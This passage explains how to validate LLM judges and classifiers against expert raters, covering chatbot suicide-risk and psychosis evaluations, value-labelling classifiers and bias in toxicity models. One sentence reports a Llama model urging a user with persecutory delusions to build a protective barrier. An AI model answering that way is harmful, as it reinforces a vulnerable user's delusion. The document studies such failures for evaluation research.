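Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* to validate VERA-MH, an evaluation of how safely chatbots handle suicide risk. In VERA-MH, one language model plays a user in distress, the chatbot under test replies, and an LLM judge rates the conversation.

The researchers simulated 90 conversations. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, with suicide risk ranging from none to immediate, and three language models each played every profile with each of three chatbots: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The rubric has five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects potential risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, stays supportive and respects the limits of AI. The best rating on each dimension is "Best Practice" and the worst is "High Potential for Harm". A middle rating covers flawed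 responses that are unlikely to do harm, and raters can also choose "Not Relevant". Raters fill in a 30-item form, and the most serious problem they mark for a dimension determines its rating.

The raters were six clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience. After training, one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists independently rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.82 from resampling whole conversations. The three clinicians all agreed on 336 of the 450 combinations of conversation and dimension, split two to one on 113, and gave three different ratings on one. The interval is probably too narrow to show how well the panel would agree on conversations with other users, because each of the ten profiles appears in nine conversations and the resampling treats those nine as unrelated.

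The researchers also calculated agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Cumulative alpha fell only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.78 to 0.77. But each batch came from a single chatbot, so the decline could reflect harder conversations as easily as a change in the raters. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the raters would have drifted further without the feedback.

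#### How the judges compared

Four language models then judged the same conversations using the clinicians' form. GPT-4o, the main judge, reached an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians themselves. The higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o is more reliable than a clinician, because a consensus removes some individual error and is therefore easier to agree with. Comparing GPT-4o with individual clinicians is fairer. It disagreed with a clinician in 232 of 1,350 pairings, and two clinicians disagreed with each other in 229 of 1,350, about 17% in both cases.

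The judges did less well on the most important rating, catching between 77% and 85% of the cases that the consensus rated "High Potential for Harm". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha with the consensus (0.82) but the lowest sensitivity to these cases (77.4%), while GPT-5.2 had the highest sensitivity (84.9%) and an alpha of 0.78. Choosing the judge with the highest alpha would therefore have meant choosing the one that missed the largest number of these cases, although the intervals for alpha overlap, so the ranking by alpha is uncertain.

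The choice of denominator can also hide misses. GPT-4o gave a milder rating than a clinician's "High Potential for Harm" in 61 of the 1,350 comparisons, or 4.5%. But clinicians gave that rating in only about 323 comparisons, and GPT-4o's rating was milder in nearly a fifth of those 323.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out across a rubric. GPT-4o was harsher than the consensus in 6.6% of comparisons overall and more lenient in another 6.6%, but the balance differed by dimension. On guiding users to human care, it was harsher in 13.3% and more lenient in 5.3%. On asking about suicide risk, it was harsher in 6.6% and more lenient in 10.5%. A developer who used these ratings to decide what to fix would put too much effort into referrals and too little into asking the user directly about suicide. This problem is visible only in the results for each dimension, which are fairly uncertain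 because each rests on fewer than 90 comparisons, after the researchers excluded any in which GPT-4o or the consensus chose "Not Relevant".

Each judge rated the full set five times, with similar results each time. Alpha between a judge's own runs ranged from 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.98 for GPT-4o, so large random variation doesn't explain the missed harms. The ratings could still be wrong, because a judge can repeat the same error in every run.

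Agreement depended on the chatbot. As a judge, GPT-4o had an alpha with the consensus of 0.92 on its own conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's. The other three judges showed a similar pattern, and the clinicians also agreed best on GPT-4o's conversations, so a judge's preference for its own provider's model may not explain the gap. During practice rounds, raters had been less consistent on chatbots with longer replies that did several things at once. The gap is hard to measure precisely with 30 conversations per chatbot, but a single overall alpha would be a poor guide to how well the judge handles a new chatbot.

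#### What the results can support

About 24% of the clinicians' ratings were "High Potential for Harm", partly because the researchers built the conversations around suicide risk. Precision measured on this set would therefore overstate precision on ordinary chatbot traffic. Clinicians rated the simulated users' way of communicating as only somewhat realistic, and in just 36.5% of ratings they judged that the users disclosed their distress with the intended degree of openness. It matters whether the set contains enough users who hint at suicidal thoughts, because they are the hardest cases for a chatbot.

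Spring Health, a mental-health company, developed VERA-MH, paid for the study, and employed all ten authors and all six raters. Bentley and colleagues point out that clinicians at one company, who share training and risk guidelines, may agree more than clinicians from different organisations would. They published the conversations, ratings and code, so outsiders can recalculate every figure. Testing whether the agreement holds beyond the company would still require a panel from elsewhere.

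An earlier prototype did much worse. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) compared the prototype's judge with 15 clinicians on 75 conversations. The judge gave "Best Practice" in 88% of its ratings, while the clinicians gave it in 46%. Clinicians chose "Actively Damaging", then the most serious rating, 7% of the time, but the judge never did, so it had zero sensitivity to the failures clinicians rated worst.

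The clinicians in that trial also disagreed with one another 57% of the time. They had received little training, and the rubric's options overlapped. Between the two studies, the team rewrote the rubric, trained the raters and changed the judge, so it's impossible to say how much each change helped. The contrast shows why a validation result applies only to the version of the classifier that was tested. *VERA-MH* (2026), by Belli, Bentley and colleagues, describes a later version with 100 user profiles and up to 35 questions for the judge, and cites the earlier agreement figures as grounds for trusting it. Bentley and colleagues more cautiously call for validation of each updated version.

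### Agreement in other clinical studies

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied chatbot replies to people with psychosis and found larger differences between judges and especially between criteria. They turned published case descriptions into 16 messages from people with delusions or hallucinations, and four language models answered each message. Two people then assessed the 64 replies on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply validated the delusion. They agreed with a kappa of 0.80 and settled their disagreements by discussion.

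Against those settled labels, kappa was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. The vote's kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. Encouraging a delusion is one of the most worrying things a chatbot can do. In one reply, a Llama model advised a user who believed hostile forces were after them to build a "physical or metaphysical" protective barrier.

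The gap is unsurprising because recognising embellishment takes more judgement than spotting a referral. Its size is uncertain because there are only 64 replies to 16 messages for each criterion. The two raters had no clinical training, so the kappas measure agreement with careful lay readers using criteria that psychologists and psychiatrists helped to write.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found similarly wide variation. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 in the 13 studies compared on that measure, with a median of 0.83. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies that reported it. One judge had a raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of 0.59, because one label dominated. Another judge's kappa for checking medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. Agreement on ordinary texts may therefore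 be a poor guide to agreement on unusual ones.

The choice of reference can change the result just as much. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (2025), by Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time, according to Li and colleagues. Matching at least one expert is easy when experts disagree. With a yes-or-no label, any answer will match someone whenever the panel splits. Readers therefore need to know which test produced a figure such as "83% agreement with experts".

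### Could the classifier replace a rater?

None of these figures has a natural pass mark. A kappa of 0.6 may be poor if experts reach 0.9 with one another, or excellent if they reach 0.5. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test that uses the raters themselves as the standard. The test checks whether the classifier matches the other raters as well as a left-out human does, and it needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts.

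For each text, the test compares how well the classifier and one left-out expert match the labels from the other experts. Suppose the classifier matches them better on 15 of 100 texts, the left-out expert matches them better on 20, and the two tie on 65. If ties count for both, the classifier does at least as well as the expert on 80% of texts, and the expert does at least as well as the classifier on 85%.

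Because human ratings cost more, the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the expert's share and checks whether the classifier's share is significantly higher than what remains. With an allowance of 0.1, the classifier in this example fails, since its lead of 0.05 is less than one standard error. With an allowance of 0.2, it passes comfortably. The researchers repeat the comparison with each rater left out in turn and correct for multiple comparisons. The classifier passes overall if it wins against at least half of the raters.

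On nine of the ten data sets that Calderon and colleagues tested, at least one language model passed with at least one prompt. But when harmful texts are rare, a classifier can pass the basic test while missing all of them. Suppose four of 100 texts are harmful and all the experts label every text correctly. A classifier that never flags anything does worse than each expert on four texts and equally well on the other 96. Each expert's lead is 0.04, so the classifier passes with an allowance of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for unbalanced labels, and anyone testing a harm classifier should use it or also report sensitivity.

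The original test also requires the same people to rate every text, which large projects rarely manage. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the texts, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the classifier's label. The classifier passes if the replacement doesn't lower alpha by more than a set margin, by default a tenth of the gap between the humans' alpha and 1. For a panel with an alpha of 0.77, the margin would be 0.023.

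Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. Of the 201 pairings of model and data set, 71 (35%) passed with the standard prompt, and 47% passed with the best prompt for each pairing. No model passed on a data set of hate speech. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations each rated for safety by 123 people, alpha among the human raters was 0.20. Replacing one rater with a model lowered it to between 0.06 and 0.16 for ten of the eleven models. About 100 texts were often enough for a model to pass, although yes-or-no labels need more.

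Both tests measure a classifier against what the raters agree on, which may be very little. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random could pass once the human raters' alpha fell below 0.1, so they recommend their test only for panels with an alpha of at least 0.2. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study barely reached that level on the scale where they agreed most.

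### When the reference label is wrong

Mistakes in the reference have a large effect on measured sensitivity when harm is rare. The previous section described three raters who are each right 90% of the time and whose majority is right 97.2% of the time. Suppose their majority label is the reference for 10,000 outputs, of which 400 are truly harmful, and a perfect classifier flags exactly those 400.

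The reference errs on 2.8% of outputs. It correctly marks about 389 of the harmful outputs and wrongly marks about 269 of the 9,600 harmless ones, for a total of 658 positives. The perfect classifier flags only 389 of those 658, so its measured sensitivity is

389 / 658 = 59%

Its measured specificity is still 99.9%. All of its apparent misses are harmless texts that the panel mislabelled. There are many of them for the same reason that the classifier in the running example has many false alarms.

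The same 2.8% error rate lowers measured sensitivity much less when harm is common. If half the outputs were harmful, the perfect classifier's measured sensitivity would be 97%. If 24% were harmful, roughly the share of high-harm ratings in the VERA-MH study, it would be 92%. Random mistakes in the consensus at that rate could therefore explain part of the judges' shortfall in that study, but not most of it.

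These calculations assume that the classifier and the panel err independently. If they err on the same texts, the comparison overstates the classifier's accuracy instead of understating it. A classifier that made exactly the same mistakes as the panel would have a measured sensitivity of 100%. Shared errors can arise when developers train a classifier on labels from similar raters, or when raters see the classifier's verdicts before giving their own.

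A common response is to have experts recheck the texts on which the classifier and the panel disagree. This can correct mistakes, but on its own it favours the classifier, because nobody rechecks the texts on which both were wrong. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well removes that advantage. Where most positives in the reference may be false, as in this example, collecting extra ratings for every text the panel first called harmful also helps.

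### Average scores and single responses

Some studies report agreement on models' average scores, which is much easier to achieve than agreement on individual replies. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four LLM judges with three people trained in psychiatry. The LLMs and the people rated replies to 1,000 mental-health messages on seven five-point scales. The researchers averaged each model's scores over the 1,000 conversations, then calculated intraclass correlations from the nine models' averages.

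OpenAI's o4-mini reached 0.95 for consistency, a version of the correlation that ignores uniform leniency, when rating how much guidance the replies gave. It ranked the models almost as the experts did. But the mean squared difference between its ratings and theirs was 1.11, so a typical gap was about one point on a five-point scale. Both results can be true because averaging over 1,000 replies shrinks a random error of one point per reply to about 0.03 points, which is small compared with the spread in the experts' averages for the nine or so models, from 3.1 to 4.5. A judge can therefore rank models well and still be of little use for deciding whether a particular reply is acceptable.

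Averaging doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction. All four judges rated empathy higher than the experts did, by 0.58 to 0.82 points. If the leniency is the same for every model, it doesn't change their ranking, but their scores are too high.

For safety, consistency was much lower, between 0.26 and 0.69. The experts' averages for the language models were all between 4.46 and 4.96. Differences this small are hard to rank, so the low consistency doesn't prove that the judges were bad at recognising unsafe replies. High consistency wouldn't have proved that they were good at it either. A model that scored 5 on 99 replies and 1 on a single dangerous reply would average 4.96, equal to the best safety score in the study, and a judge that missed the dangerous reply would give the model an average of 5.00.

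## Validating classifiers of expressed values

A harm classifier usually labels a text as harmful or not, while a value classifier has to choose among many values, several of which may be present at once. People can reasonably disagree about which value matters most, so it is harder to define an error, and two studies can report the same agreement figure after counting errors in very different ways.

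Value classifiers also differ in what they report. Some record only whether a text invokes a value. Others also record stance, meaning whether the text endorses the value or argues against it. A third kind records a position on a disputed topic, such as support for immigration, instead of named values. Presence labels don't distinguish a sentence saying that a law protects free speech from one saying that it destroys free speech, because both invoke freedom. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, used a data set whose annotators had marked each value as "attained" or "constrained", but merged the two labels because they were studying presence. A classifier trained on the merged labels doesn't learn to tell the two free speech sentences apart.

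### Schwartz's circle of values

Many value classifiers take their labels from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values names ten:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thinking and acting for oneself), stimulation (new and exciting experiences), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through ability), power (status and control over others) |
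| Conservation | Security (a safe and stable life), conformity (keeping to social norms), tradition (respect for customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (care for people one is close to), universalism (care for everyone and for nature) |

The ten values form a circle in this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values express compatible motives, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, conflict. Neighbouring values differ only slightly. For example, a reply that urges a user to help a refugee family could express benevolence or universalism, depending on whether the family lives next door or abroad.

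A newer version of the theory divides the circle into 19 values. Yeste and Rosso number them from 0 to 18 and define the distance between values i and j as

d = (2/19) × min(|i − j|, 19 − |i − j|)

Neighbouring values are about 0.11 apart and the most distant pairs about 0.95. Yeste and Rosso used these distances to adjust a trained classifier's output, favouring sets of nearby values and discouraging opposing ones. This made the label sets fit the theory better, but F1 stayed about the same because Yeste and Rosso had only considered settings that preserved it. A good fit with the theory is therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct. For example, a sentence about trading freedom for security should get both labels even though the two values conflict.

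### A value in a text and a value of the model

A label can correctly describe a text even if the model that wrote it had little choice about the content. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of conversations with its model Claude, discusses a user who asks for a prayer. Religious devotion clearly guides the prayer's wording, so that label is correct, but it is weak evidence of whether Claude would favour religion when giving advice. Huang and colleagues think that Claude's willingness to write such a text implies some acceptance of the values in it, since Claude refuses content it strongly disagrees with, but they distinguish accommodating a request from endorsing a view.

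A classifier's output also depends on its prompt. Huang and colleagues tried their classifier on a public conversation in which an assistant shortened product titles for a seller of artificial food. It listed "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence". With a stricter prompt, which counted only values that the assistant stated outright, it returned "none". Both answers are defensible, but a reader who sees "efficiency" in a table of a model's values needs to know which prompt produced it.

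A value that appears across unrelated tasks is more likely to be the model's own than one that appears in only a few. In the Claude conversations, "transparency" and "helpfulness" varied least from task to task. This could reflect a stable tendency in Claude, but the same pattern would appear if the classifier defaulted to those labels when no more specific one applied.

### Detection, then stance: ValueJudge

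In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether models act on the values they claim to have. For each of 4,941 situations in which someone needs advice, they asked a model whether it would encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. They then had the model write the advice and used an LLM judge, ValueJudge, to label the values in it.

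ValueJudge first uses GPT-4.1-mini to list the values present in the text. GPT-4.1 then scores each listed value +1 if the text encourages acting on it, −1 if the text discourages it, and 0 if the text discusses it neutrally. Any value missing from the list counts as absent, so the second step can't recover values that the first step missed.

Two human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.75 on whether a value was present and 0.81 on the full set of four labels (+1, 0, −1 and absent). Kappa can be higher on the more detailed task because two people are less likely to match by chance when they have four labels to choose from. The pattern makes sense if the annotators seldom disagreed about a value's direction once both had noticed it. ValueJudge's agreement with human labels was well below that between the two annotators, with a kappa of about 0.62 on 240 examples, though Rakshit and colleagues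 call this substantial.

Errors by the judge make a model look less consistent than it is. Rakshit and colleagues scored consistency with an F1 averaged over the three stances, on which GPT-4o scored 0.45 and random labels about 0.30. If the three stances were equally common, the human labels were correct and the judge's kappa against them was 0.62, the judge would be right about 75% of the time. A perfectly consistent model would then score roughly 0.75 instead of 1. GPT-4o's score is far enough below 0.75 that judge error probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.45 and a perfect score. Judge error could more easily explain why GPT-4o's score fell from 0.45 to 0.42 when it reasoned before replying, because a slightly higher error rate on those replies would be enough.

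Some of the remaining gap may arise because Rakshit and colleagues treated an absent value as neutral for this comparison. If a model's stated values include encouraging benevolence, and it then gives sound mortgage advice without mentioning anyone's welfare, that counts as a mismatch on benevolence, though few people would call it a failure to act on those values.

Rakshit and colleagues also used the judge to improve the replies. An automated editor rewrote GPT-4o's advice wherever the labels differed from the values the model had claimed, which raised the score from 0.45 to 0.54 after one round and 0.58 after two. The same pipeline guided the rewriting and scored the result, so a higher score is unsurprising and the human comparison is more informative. Excluding ties, people who didn't know which reply was which judged the rewritten one a better match for the claimed values in 68% of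 comparisons after one round and 65% after two. The rewriting therefore seems to have made an improvement that people could see. Their judgments showed no further gain from the second round, though 60 comparisons per version are too few to rule out a modest one.

### Choosing a label and approving one

How researchers ask people about a label can matter as much as the label's quality. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Language models supplied the original labels. Two of the study's twelve annotators then read each text without seeing its label and chose the most prominent value.

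At least one of the two annotators chose the models' label for 950 texts, or 95%. Both chose it for 611, or 61%. Of the 2,000 individual judgements behind these figures, 78% matched the label.

The 95% and 61% figures differ because of 339 texts on which one annotator chose the models' label and the other chose something else. The 95% figure includes these as successes, although the other annotator's label had equal human support. This is reasonable for showing that the models' labels are defensible, but too generous for reporting what share of a model's outputs express universalism. Replacing each of those 339 labels with the other annotator's choice would change the shares but leave the support figure at 95%. The 61% figure is too strict because it treats texts as failures even when the annotators disagreed with each other. The two annotators chose the same value for only 624 texts (kappa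 0.58).

These texts were also easier than most. Chetvergov and colleagues started with 43,165 texts that two language models had both labelled, kept the 14,516 on which the models had independently chosen the same value, and then took the highest-scoring texts for each value. The annotators also had to choose a value for every text, so the Russian study can't measure how often a classifier finds a value where people see none. Anyone estimating a value's frequency needs that false-alarm rate, because many texts may express no value. Yeste and Rosso report that about half the sentences in their data don't.

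Chetvergov and colleagues tested 20 language models on the 1,000 texts, and the models' first choice matched the label 68% of the time. On the 611 texts that met the stricter criterion of confirmation by both annotators, it matched 71% of the time, and the models' ranking was almost identical.

Half of the models' errors were confusions between neighbouring values, about twice the share that their general label preferences would produce. Many of these confusions ran in one direction, with the models labelling 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. Universalism made up just 5.8% of their answers, although it was the label for 10% of the texts. Someone using such a classifier would underestimate how much concern for humanity at large a chatbot expresses. Merging the two values into self-transcendence removes this confusion, and the merged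 group made up 18.2% of the models' answers, compared with a true share of 20%.

Other confusions depended on the model. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of stimulation texts as hedonism. Two teams using different models on the same outputs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a chatbot expresses more hedonism or more stimulation. Giving the models definitions might have helped, since they received only the names of the ten values, while the annotators had a guide to them.

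Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, also report 95%, but from a much easier test. They had GPT-4o-mini rate how important each Schwartz value was to a short judgement about a situation, such as giving one's life to save others, and kept every value rated 4 or 5 out of 5. They took 300 of these labels for each value and divided the 3,000 among ten psychologists, who marked 95% of them "Correct" and the rest "Wrong".

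Approving a label is easier than choosing the same one independently. In the Russian study, an annotator who chose benevolence might well have accepted universalism if someone had proposed it. Seeing a proposed label can also change a rater's mind, as Schroeder and colleagues found with crowd workers. Because each label went to one psychologist, the check can't show whether psychologists agreed with one another. It also covered only the values that GPT-4o-mini assigned, not those it missed, so the 95% estimates precision and leaves sensitivity unknown.

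Parappan and Henao say they wanted only to substantiate the labels, and the check is reasonable for that purpose. They could have made it more demanding by mixing in some deliberately wrong labels. If the psychologists had approved many of those too, the 95% would mean little. Blind labelling has a different weakness when raters are allowed to choose only one value for a text that expresses several, as in the Russian study. Letting raters select every value they see, without showing them the classifier's answer, avoids both problems.

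### How Anthropic checked Values in the Wild

Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 308,000 conversations that called for subjective judgement and had it describe the values in each with its own short labels, rather than choose from a fixed list. This produced 3,307 distinct labels for the AI's values, which the researchers grouped into a hierarchy. To protect privacy, no person read those conversations, so people checked Claude's labelling on other conversations, which users had submitted as feedback.

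Six reviewers examined the classifier's output on 80 of these. Two people would rarely word a list of values identically, so each reviewer thought of the values they would have named and checked that the output covered them. They also checked that the classifier's written reasoning inferred neither too much nor too little. This method is better than marking single labels right or wrong because reviewers can notice a missing value, but they are still approving an answer they have seen.

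The output passed in 98.8% of cases for the AI's values, or 79 of 80 conversations. The 95% confidence interval is about 93% to nearly 100%, assuming the 80 resemble the conversations in the study. They may not, because people who submit feedback may have unusual conversations. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another, and they list this as a limitation.

The classifier also rated how Claude responded to the user's values, on a scale from strong support to strong resistance. The pass rate for these ratings was 90%. Reviewers found it hard to separate mild from strong support, and the classifier often chose "strong support" when a user had simply asked for persuasive writing. The reported share of strongly supportive conversations, 28.2%, may therefore be too high. The check is even less informative about strong resistance, which made up 3.0% of conversations,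 because a sample of 80 would contain only two or three examples.

Because a Claude model labelled Claude's conversations, it may have labelled helpfulness, the most common value at 23.4%, too readily. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that a Claude model may also understand Claude's principles better than an outsider would. Blind human labels for a few hundred conversations would help show which effect is larger. This matters beyond the study because other researchers have reused the labels. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) drew on them for a set of 48 values to classify models' arguments, and cautions that they come from one family of models acting as assistants.

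### When the classifier creates the finding

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected 588 story morals from people in 14 language communities and compared them with 392 written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the same stories. They then used the same two models as classifiers, asking each whether a moral expressed each of Schwartz's ten values. The share of morals with none of the ten depended heavily on which model did the classifying:

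| | GPT-4o as classifier | Gemini as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written morals with no Schwartz value | 35.9% | 4.8% |
| Model-written morals with no Schwartz value | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Wu and Piper could have reported that more than a third of the lessons people draw from stories fall outside Schwartz's theory if they had used only GPT-4o, or that the theory covers nearly all of them if they had used only Gemini. The two classifiers agreed on 85.3% of their yes-or-no labels, but each lesson received ten such labels, so they disagreed on an average of about one and a half labels per lesson. A single disagreement can decide whether a lesson has no values or one.

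The direction of the result is more reliable, because both classifiers found no value more often in human morals than in model-written ones. They also ranked the values similarly by frequency. Wu and Piper suggest that models state widely shared values more explicitly than people do, which fits their examples. One person's moral was "Fate always finds you", while GPT-4o wrote "The pursuit of truth and inner freedom requires courage". But GPT-4o and Gemini had also written the model morals, and they may recognise values more readily in their own phrasing.

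Wu and Piper warn against treating either model's labels as ground truth, and they had no human labels to compare them with. A panel could find out whether 36% or 5% is more accurate without rating all 980 morals. It could rate the human morals to which GPT-4o assigned no value and Gemini assigned at least one (at least 180 or so), plus a random sample of the rest to catch errors the classifiers share.

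### From stance labels to a value profile

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) classified a model's positions on disputed topics, rather than named values, so that they could follow those positions during training. They chose 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, with 50 questions on each. At regular points in training, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The judge has to rate the stance towards the topic, not the question, because a "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" opposes immigration.

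The model's value profile for a topic is the average of the probabilities over all its answers on that topic, three numbers that add up to 1. Bhatia and colleagues define drift magnitude as the change in one of these numbers between two points in training. If support goes from 0.30 to 0.20 and neutrality from 0.50 to 0.70, the drift magnitudes are −0.10 and +0.20. Drift time is the fraction of a training phase that passes before the number comes close to its highest or lowest value.

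The largest shifts came early, when Bhatia and colleagues trained base models on example conversations. When they trained Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its neutral score on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutrality barely changed and support rose by 0.15. They conclude that later training on ranked pairs of answers, using standard data sets, changes a model's positions very little. Their figures include an exception, a rise of 0.27 in support for climate action with a method called SimPO.

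The profile loses some distinctions. A support score of 0.5 could come from a model that takes each side half the time, or from answers so ambiguous that GPT-4o splits its probability. The neutral label covers both balanced answers and answers that avoid the question, so a rise in neutrality may only mean that the model has learned to avoid questions. Some topics are also poorly defined. For example, defences of traditional marriage and of same-sex marriage could both be said to support "family and relationship values".

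Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the stances of answers. Two of the researchers checked its labels for 100 answers and agreed with 92% (confidence interval roughly 85% to 96%). They reviewed GPT-4o's labels rather than assigning their own blind. The sample covered 11 topics, with about nine answers per topic, too few to reveal a topic on which GPT-4o does badly. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro label 25,000 answers, and it matched GPT-4o on 93%. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of GPT-4o, but both models could misread the same answers.

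This check is probably enough to support the shift of 0.38, because errors on 8% of answers couldn't produce it unless the error rate changed a great deal during training. It gives much less support to small drifts, such as the changes of 0.05 on abortion after one kind of later training. The judge may also not be equally accurate on base and trained models, because base models tend to ramble and trained models write in a more orderly way. Human labels from the beginning and end of training would test that directly.

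Multiple-choice questions don't need a stance classifier to interpret the answers, which removes one source of error. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They counted how often the model chose each group's answer and divided one group's count by the total for both, so a score of 0.5 means the model chose the two groups' answers equally often. But the score only measures what a model picks from a list, and in Rakshit and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's advice often didn't match the values it had picked from a list beforehand.

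## Finding bias between groups, languages and models

If a classifier flags texts in one group more often than in another, it may be biased, or texts in the first group may be harmful more often. Bias here means differential error, where sensitivity or specificity differs between groups, so the classifier treats texts differently although experts rate them alike. The groups can be texts that mention different people, texts in different dialects or languages, or replies written by different models.

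The classifier in the running example flags 8% of outputs when 4% are harmful. Suppose it flags 11% in a second group. If the panel judged 8% of that group's outputs harmful, the classifier's usual error rates would produce this result without any bias. But the classifier would also flag about 11% if only 4% were harmful and its specificity fell from 95% to 92%. Because the flag rate is about the same in both cases, distinguishing them requires expert ratings from both groups.

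Real differences in toxicity between groups of comments can be large. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers label 1.8 million online comments. The workers labeled 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned gay people. If a classifier flags comments that mention gay people more often, at least part of that gap reflects a real difference in toxicity.

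### Swapping identity terms in fixed sentences

In the best-known early case, Jigsaw's own researchers reported that early toxicity models gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man" (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*). The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the models had learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

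To measure the problem, the researchers wrote template sentences whose label shouldn't depend on which group they mention. "I hate all ___" is toxic and "___ people are just like everyone else" is not. Filling the blanks with about 50 identity terms produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Dixon and colleagues then calculated the false-positive rate (FPR, or one minus specificity) for each term t and added up the gaps from the overall rate:

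false-positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

A perfectly even classifier scores zero. They did the same for misses.

This test takes little work because the person who writes each template also sets its label, and nobody needs to know who wrote a comment. But it covers only the listed terms and very simple sentences. People also refer to groups indirectly, for example as "people who do not believe in any god", which a list of terms will miss.

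The swapped terms must also be interchangeable. Names are convenient because "I hate" is about as rude whichever singer's name follows it. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. With a threshold of 0.7, only the first would count as toxic.

### Comparing error rates between subgroups

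To avoid artificial sentences, researchers can label real texts from each group and compare the classifier's error rates. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) did this for African-American English in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They trained a classifier on a widely used set of about 25,000 tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white Americans.

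Overall accuracy would have hidden this, because it was higher for African-American English (94.3%, against 87.5%). If crowd workers had labelled more than about 12% of the dialect's tweets non-offensive, the false alarms alone would have pushed accuracy below 94.3%, so the workers must have labelled at least about 88% offensive. The tweets weren't typical, because the people who collected them had searched for terms from a hate-speech database, but the workers may also have misread the dialect.

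Sap and colleagues next ran the classifier on a much larger, unlabelled collection of tweets. It assigned about 39% of the probability to "offensive" for African-American English and 19% for white-aligned English. They state that, without labels, they had to assume the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) audited five sets of training data. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), classifiers trained on each of the five predicted abuse more often in African-American English.

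Error rates depend on the threshold, so Borkan and colleagues proposed measures that use the scores directly. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. It is 1 for perfect ordering and 0.5 for random ordering. They calculate it three ways for each group, where "background" means all the other texts:

| Measure | Toxic texts from | Non-toxic texts from | A low value suggests |
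|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | The classifier can't tell toxic from non-toxic within the group |
| BPSN AUC | the background | the group | False alarms in the group |
| BNSP AUC | the group | the background | Misses in the group |

On template sentences containing "homosexual", Perspective's first toxicity model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It separated toxic from non-toxic sentences containing the word well, but it scored both so high that the non-toxic ones outranked toxic sentences about other groups more often than not. By version 6, the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.91.

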